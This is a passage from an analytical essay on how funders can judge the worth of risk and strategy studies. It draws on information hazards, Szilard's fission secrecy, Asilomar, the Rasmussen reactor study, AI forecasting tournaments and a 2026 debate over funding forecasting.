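The analyst and the board should then agree which result would change the choice. A and B are equally good when the chance of a fast takeoff is about 36%, so the board might agree in writing to fund B if the study puts the chance lower than that. If the members can't name any result that would move them, the analyst has learned before doing the study that this board doesn't need it. A written agreement also makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result, which is a particular danger when the client is paying the analyst.

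The report should follow the format of the documents its reader already uses. This board needs one page with a recommendation, the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, the 36% threshold and the main reasons the estimate could be wrong. The model can go in an appendix. A government department might want an entry for its risk register instead, and an AI developer might want a test with a pass mark.

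Getting a firm commitment from the board may take only a few meetings. By the earlier calculation, it raises the most the study is worth from $1.5 million, when there is only a 50% chance that the board will follow the result, to $2.8 million. (The lower figure is slightly more than half the higher one because the cost of the study comes out of the same $20 million.)

An analyst without a client can begin with a small study and use it to decide whom to approach. GCRI recommends consulting decision-makers from then on, because their reactions show which further analysis they would use.

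### How results can do harm

Rozendal and colleagues list three ways in which strategy research might do harm:

- **Information hazards.** Researchers may discover new routes to catastrophe and inspire someone malicious or careless to try them. They may also reveal plans to people with conflicting goals, who can then frustrate those plans.
- **Strategic confusion.** Bad research makes good research harder to find. Researchers who exaggerate how uncertain everything is may also hold back careful people while careless ones go ahead.
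- **Wasted resources.** The same people and money might have achieved more elsewhere, and it is difficult to tell even afterwards.

They still advise researchers to share strategic ideas, even rough ones, unless the ideas are hazardous. They also think strategy research is less likely than other work to do direct harm, because its recommendations are general and there is time to correct them before anyone carries them out.

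Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives reasons to doubt that generality makes research safe. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False or muddled claims can also do damage, but they belong under strategic confusion. He distinguishes six ways in which information can carry the risk, and three of them matter most here:

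- **Data:** specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Ideas:** a general concept, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a capable developer needs.
- **Attention:** a signal that some known fact is especially important. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an attacker may conclude that viruses are the most promising weapon.

The other three are setting an example that people copy, giving an impression of oneself, and describing something so vividly that it provokes a harmful reaction. The second can lead serious academics to avoid an important topic that attracts cranks, because they fear for their reputations.

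Attention hazards are a particular problem for the kinds of analysis funders find most useful. A fault tree identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would produce a disaster, so a good one could guide an attacker as well as a defender. This is true even if every fact in it is already public, because the analyst has saved the attacker the work of searching.

Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. His paper doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so it can help a researcher notice a hazard but not decide what to do about it.

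### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Muehlhauser's 2012 list included a study of scientists who gave up research they considered dangerous. Szilard continued his research but tried to persuade his whole field to stop publishing its results. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one, and took out a secret British patent on the idea. When he heard in January 1939 about the discovery of uranium fission, he wanted physicists to keep further results from Germany.

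Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews. The crucial question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

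Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing in New York. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date and delay printing, and laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

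The plan quickly gained support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it in Britain, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold future results, and the organizers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*. The French were the main group that had not joined.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding if others published first. They also thought that bombs were many years away and that the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the key result, so it seemed too late for secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

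On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia physicists released their papers too. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, three scientists sent the authorities two letters. Official research began in both countries. The French results may also have encouraged the Soviet programme.

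A second attempt at secrecy did better. In 1940 Columbia kept secret a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Then two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Protests against their paper helped Gregory Breit persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, American scientists were censoring all their own fission research without government involvement.

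It is hard to say how much this achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's full study, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation. But this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein thinks the campaign's most important effect was to get physicists used to reviewing papers for security, a practice that later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy system.

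### A pause in genetic engineering

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, made their concerns public instead. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) begins the story in 1972, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg paused the experiment after consulting colleagues.

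New methods soon made such work much easier. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and everyone observed it, including those who disagreed. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which provided most of the funding, then made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

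This analysis had an audience from the start, because the people assessing the danger would have to stop their own experiments. They also had selfish reasons to act. Many wanted to avoid government regulation, and a law professor's talk on liability frightened the participants the evening before they produced their recommendations.

Openness was safer for Berg than it would have been for Szilard. The biologists mainly feared accidents in their own laboratories, and warning everyone helped prevent those accidents, whereas Szilard feared what an enemy would do with the results. The 1975 conference deliberately left out biological weapons, where the need to warn people about accidents would have conflicted with the need to keep results from an enemy.

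Asilomar is easy to overrate. Its guidelines improved laboratory safety, but the dangers they addressed turned out to be close to non-existent, so we can't tell whether they would have prevented a disaster. The weakened bacteria developed for safety were hardier than scientists had believed. Berg and others noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's.

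### What these cases can show about AI

In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to reduce the risk from AI. Both dealt with new and complicated dangers where learning from mistakes could do too much harm. But the biologists at Asilomar had more support from leading scientists in their field, and they were worried about experiments they could already do. AI safety work at the time mostly addressed dangers at least fifteen years away. The difference in timing has since narrowed for people who accept forecasts such as Kokotajlo's, which has the automated coder arriving in 2028.

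The two histories show that a voluntary pause can hold without legal force, at least in a small field whose funders cooperate, and that one determined group can defeat an agreement to keep results secret. They don't show how often either happens. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, partly because of commercial pressure. AI companies face a great deal of that pressure.

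Historians' choice of cases can mislead us about how often voluntary restraint by scientists succeeds. Suppose scientists have tried it 40 times and succeeded ten times (these numbers are invented). If historians write about eight of the successes and four of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 67% instead of 25%. The bias can also run the other way, because a scientist who drops a dangerous idea without telling anyone leaves no case to study.

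Selection also happens within a single case. Grace notes that the main actions at Asilomar probably look effective because people picked them out afterwards for being important. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's patent looks visionary only if we ignore the many wrong ideas in it, and that British physicists in 1934 had reasonable grounds to treat him as something of a crank. Anyone who uses Szilard to argue for heeding early warnings should also count the warnings from people who turned out to be wrong.

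A 2025 workshop on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, drew a hopeful lesson from the same period. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed strict rules on genetic research and later became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. Biogen chose the city for a pilot plant because its rules were clear and consistent. This is good evidence that strict rules needn't drive an industry away. But Cambridge also had leading universities, and we would need to compare other cities with similar rules before concluding that regulation attracts companies.

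### Choosing how much to publish

AI researchers have already faced this choice. In 2018 MIRI stopped openly publishing all its findings. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction so far to worries about openness. Limited circulation, as in the 1939 plan to exchange manuscripts, is a third option between full publication and silence. A researcher can choose among the three as follows.

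1. **Decide who will see an alarming result before starting.** Once a team has found something dangerous, its members may want credit for it. Someone outside the team should help judge the hazard, since scientists tend to underrate the risks of their own work.
2. **Separate the conclusion from the method.** Readers can often act on the finding that a safeguard is weak without knowing how to defeat it. Check that the conclusion isn't a hazard by itself, as the idea of a fission bomb was.
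3. **Ask who could use the information.** Consider who could reduce the danger with it, who could do harm with it, and whether the second group would soon find it anyway.
4. **Ask who else knows.** If four groups have the result and each has an independent 80% chance of staying silent, the chance that all four do is only 41%.
5. **Count what secrecy would cost.** Include mistakes that outsiders would have caught, and help that never reaches allies.
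6. **Choose the most open option that is safe enough, and set a date to review it.**

Suppose a study finds a way to steal AI models (the numbers here are invented). Publishing everything would let defenders prevent 10 units of harm, and telling only the main developers would let them prevent 6. If attackers would otherwise miss the method, publishing would also cause 12 units of harm, and telling only the developers would cause an average of 2 through leaks. The table shows the net benefit of each option.

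| Chance that attackers would otherwise miss the method | Publish everything | Tell only developers | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 100% | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Full publication is best if that chance is below 40%, and limited circulation is best if it is higher. Silence is the worst option in the first two rows because it leaves the developers undefended. Silence would be best if nobody could fix the weakness, because sharing it would then risk leaks without any benefit.

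Such a table can easily leave out the drawbacks of secrecy. Keeping the carbon measurement secret misled Germany, but British scientists also went on thinking carbon was an unlikely choice. In 1945 Bush argued that the US couldn't keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. With AI, secrecy may prevent outsiders from checking an important claim, as when METR studied Anthropic's research and Anthropic removed from the study most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

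Researchers are also personally worse off when they don't publish. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their work, and Breit planned to publish withheld papers later with their original dates. A funder who asks for secrecy could also compensate researchers, for example by arranging a confidential review of their work that future employers can rely on.

The review date matters because secrecy can outlast its purpose. The physicists who began censoring themselves thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

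## Checking afterwards whether an analysis paid off

A funder looking back at a study has three separate things to check: whether the analysis was right, whether it changed a decision, and whether the new decision was better than what would have happened anyway. The British report that Vannevar Bush acted on in 1941 was right that the US could build an atomic bomb, and it changed what the American government did. People still argue about whether the world is better for it.

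### Why one test doesn't settle the next

The same British report shows how a study can pass the first test and fail the second. It was just as accurate while the chairman of the uranium committee was keeping it to himself. A wrong analysis can also change a decision, and a decision can change soon after a study for reasons that have nothing to do with it. We can allow for that last possibility with a simple formula:

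Credit = (chance of the change with the study − chance without it) × gain from the change

Suppose a foundation reads a $500,000 study and then moves $5 million to a programme that does 40% more good per dollar (these numbers are invented). The move does as much good as an extra $2 million of grants to the old programme. If there was a 60% chance that the board would have made the same move without the study, the study was worth the remaining 40% of the $2 million, or $800,000, which is more than it cost. If that chance was 80%, the study was worth $400,000, which is less than it cost. The foundation therefore has to know what the board was already likely to do, which is very hard to reconstruct a year later.

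The outcome is a poor guide to whether an analysis passes any of the three tests. A fast takeoff doesn't refute a study that gave a slow one a 70% chance, and a sensible grant can fail through bad luck.

### Rasmussen's reactor study

Muehlhauser opened his 2012 list with an analysis that would have been worth doing if people had acted on it. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. The study cost $3 million over three years, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975.

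The fault-tree method was still unproven for anything as complex as a reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one official, Hanauer, who asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The final report, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. It identified transients (disturbances to normal operation), small leaks of cooling water and human error as important contributors to the risk. The regulator's press release instead emphasised the reassuring totals. It put a nearby resident's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion.

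Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary in particular. The regulator appointed seven outside reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. After a year, the reviewers concluded that the method was sound but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low.

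One reason was that the team had handled common-cause failures poorly. These are failures in which a single event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed (invented numbers again). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. If a flood or a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the true figure is about 11 times as high. The team also made errors that overstated the risk, such as not accounting for people's ability to improvise during an accident, which people had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

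Lewis and colleagues also found the report so hard to follow that nobody could check it properly. They thought its executive summary described the contents poorly and played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. The summary was the least reliable part of the analysis, but it was by far the most widely read and had the most influence. The most useful findings, which concerned transients, small leaks and human error, had very little influence, and the regulator's own priorities did not adequately reflect them.

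### January and March 1979

On 18 January 1979 the regulator responded with a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The regulator withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to rank accident sequences or compare designs where the data allowed, though not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would now also get the critical review.

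This was easy to mistake for a complete rejection. A few days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the regulator had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report.

Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March, a disturbance in the water supply shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined all three contributors that Rasmussen's team had identified.

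That October, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It criticised regulators for concentrating on large pipe breaks while neglecting smaller accidents that developed slowly and depended on what operators did. The regulator's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also found that the main problems were in management rather than hardware. The American Nuclear Society now credits the 1975 study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident.

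### Could anyone have known to trust it?

Commenters on Muehlhauser's list asked how anyone could have known beforehand that this study deserved to be believed. In 1975 they might not have known. But by September 1978, more than six months before the accident, the reviewers had identified which parts of the study were reliable and had told the regulator that it was paying too little attention to small leaks and human error.

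The regulator also didn't need to be sure that Rasmussen's ranking was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving inspectors and researchers from large pipe breaks to small leaks would do 3 units of good if the ranking was right and 1 unit of harm if it was wrong. The move is then worthwhile if the ranking has more than a 25% chance of being right.

A ranking can also be right when the total is badly wrong. If the estimate for every type of accident is ten times too low, so is the total, but the order of the accidents stays the same. Errors that affect some accidents more than others can still change the order. If the estimated failure rate of every component is ten times too low, the estimate for an accident that takes one failure is ten times too low, but the estimate for one that takes two independent failures is a hundred times too low. The reviewers also weren't convinced that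 fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Since no fault tree can be complete, it is safer to rely on one to draw attention to a neglected danger than to dismiss a danger.

Some of this is hindsight. Muehlhauser could pick this study in 2012 because an accident had followed it, and few people remember the studies whose warnings came to nothing. The case is good evidence that a regulator can overlook a useful finding in a flawed report, but it doesn't show how often such reports contain one.

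Judged by the three tests, the study got its ranking largely right but its stated precision wrong, and it changed few of the decisions that mattered before the accident. No one can know whether acting on it would have prevented the accident, but better training on small leaks would have addressed the mistake the operators made.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

A regulator can compare a reactor study with later accidents, but the long-run forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can't be checked for decades. Participants also answered short-run questions, and 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group of participants had given to the eventual results of four tests of AI.

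| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. (The AI Futures Project made the opposite error about 2025, by its own grading of *AI 2027*.)

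Someone who can't decide between the two groups' long-run estimates might start by giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3%, which produces an estimate of 1.7%. On average, the experts gave the four results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If we treat the results as a single piece of evidence, the weight on the experts rises to 72% and the estimate to about 2.3%. If we multiply the probabilities as though the results were independent, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1 and the estimate rises to almost 3%. Treating the results as a single piece of evidence is more reasonable, because all four depend heavily on the general pace of AI progress.

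Even the smaller shift assumes that people who are better at predicting test scores are also better at judging extinction risk. The tournament doesn't support this, since participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risks. Similarly, in a separate survey on AI progress, people who expected advanced AI before 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, according to the organiser's comment on a LessWrong post about forecasting.

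The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. One explanation is that experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

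Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious problem for judging forecasts of extinction, because a rule that always predicts survival will have been right every time anyone can check it.

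Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 97%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so survival would be only very slight evidence that the superforecasters were right about AI.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would be a larger error for the superforecasters than most of their errors so far, but it would be better evidence about AI timelines than about the chance of extinction. The tournament's short-run results therefore give little reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk to the other's. Its long-run forecasts remain useful as a record of what people believe and for comparing dangers within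 one group's answers.

### The dispute over funding forecasting

In April 2026, a successful forecaster argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that charitable funders had already paid for enough forecasting to know that it had failed. In the post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) wrote that donors connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting.

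Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold for about a year. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems to solve with it. Other charities could point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria, but he knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He also argued that hits-based giving makes sense only if funders stop supporting work that doesn't produce hits.

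Some of his figures were wrong or disputed. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, replied to the post that it had not received millions in grants, and Abramovitch agreed to correct this. But the centre also thought that forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to help with actual decisions. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), a response published two days later, estimated that one funder, Coefficient Giving, had provided about $50 million over nearly a decade, which is closer to five million a year than the ten million it stated. It defended the platforms as a public good like Wikipedia and said that tens of thousands of people consult them every day.

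Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its dedicated forecasting fund on 30 March, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. This suggests that forecasting projects now have to compete more directly with other ways of reducing the same risk.

### The institute's reply

In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Josh Rosenberg disclosed that he is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute. He reported that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on how to handle increasingly capable models, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies. Most of the details are confidential.

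Rosenberg's best public example is a grant programme. The tournament's forecasts suggested that AI would soon get near-perfect scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests wasn't what people really disagreed about. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests. He says the institute was told that its work had played a role, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

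This is reasonable evidence on the second test. It's an odd case on the first, because the same forecasters had greatly underestimated how quickly the scores would rise, but they were right about the direction, which was enough for this decision. The third test is harder because Rosenberg claims only that the tournament partly inspired the programme, and the funder might have noticed for itself that the old tests were becoming too easy.

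A commenter applied both of the later tests to the companies' policies. He thought the policies were poor and would probably have been the same without the institute. If its advice did have an effect, he thought it may have made them worse, because superforecasters tend to give low estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned AI's contribution to biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. An outsider can't tell who is right without the details.

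Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and that he was underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress. He remained uncertain whether the research would have enough impact in future, but thought that cheaper forecasts made by AI could help a lot. He also argued that the fair comparison is with think tanks and groups that publish data, whose effects are just as hard to trace.

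That comparison is a reason to excuse the lack of proof, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were worth the money. To repay $50 million, they would have to make $2.5 billion of other spending 2% more effective, or $500 million 10% more effective. Governments and foundations spend enough on AI for this to be possible. Whether it has happened depends on a few large decisions that outsiders can't inspect. The institute has shown confidential case studies to its funders, who are in a better position to judge but also have a stake in their past grants. An independent reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement and interviewed the decision-makers could settle more than another exchange of posts.

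Someone on the LessWrong copy of the post asked for an example of a concrete decision. One reader described using prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep. This example clearly passes the second test. Whether it passes the first is doubtful. Another reader pointed out that traders have little reason to bet on a disaster that would make money worthless, so the market price may be too low. Nobody can apply the third test unless there is a war or a false alarm.

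In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner complains that many people in this community like to read forecasts but few change their plans because of them. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, commented on Abramovitch's post that she knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts affect decisions, though she was working on one.

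### The 2012 list, 14 years later

The table applies the same questions to Muehlhauser's list. It covers the reactor study, the five works he named, and the economic study of self-improving AI, which was one of the three projects waiting for funds.

| Work | Finished? | Decision informed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety study | Yes, 1975 | Meant for Congress's review of accident liability | Little effect on safety priorities before 1979; the regulator then backed wider use of the method |
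| Brain emulation roadmap | Yes, 2008, as a first draft | No specific decision identified | Gives researchers a baseline for measuring progress |
| *Superintelligence* | Yes, 2014 | No single decision | Widely read, but its effect is hard to separate from that of AI progress itself |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Yes, 2008 | No specific decision identified | A reference work; later forecasters mostly use a stricter definition |
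| Computer model of AI risk | Apparently not | None | None found; later teams built other models |
| Study of scientists who gave up dangerous research | Unclear; Grace published related case studies in 2015 | No specific decision identified | Supplies examples for debates about restraint |
| Economic study of self-improving AI | Yes, 2013 | No specific decision identified | Cunningham and colleagues took up the question in 2026 with formal models and data |

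Most of the work was completed, but the third column is nearly empty. This could mean that the analyses changed very little or that nobody recorded what they changed. A book may have altered thousands of career choices without leaving any evidence a funder could use. For most of these works, it is now too late to find out, because nobody recorded readers' plans beforehand.

### What to record before a study starts

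A funder can avoid this problem by writing a page or two of notes. Coefficient Giving's staff already do part of this when they predict the outcomes of their own grants.

1. **Record the decision.** Name the options, the money involved, who will choose and when. Ask each person with a vote what they would choose today and how likely they are to change their mind without the study.
2. **Record what each result would lead to.** The board's written agreement to fund programme B below a 36% chance of a fast takeoff would do.
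3. **Ask the analysts for predictions that someone can check.** At least a few should have answers within two years. Put a simple forecast next to each one, such as no change or a continued trend, so that the analysts have something to beat.
4. **Give a dated copy to someone outside the project.** If the subject is sensitive, this person can keep it confidential and report only whether the predictions and intentions held up.
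5. **Write down the actual choice within a month of the result.** Include the reasons, and any other event that pushed the same way. If several teams could use the study, give it to half of them first, chosen at random, and compare their choices before the others see it.
6. **Score all the studies together on a fixed date.** Include those that changed nothing.

Suppose a funder buys ten studies and expects each to have a 25% chance of changing a choice. If that estimate is right, there is about a 24% chance that at most one will, so a single success is no reason to stop funding studies. If none of them changes a choice, which would happen only 6% of the time, the funder should suspect that 25% was too optimistic and use a lower estimate when scoring the next proposal.
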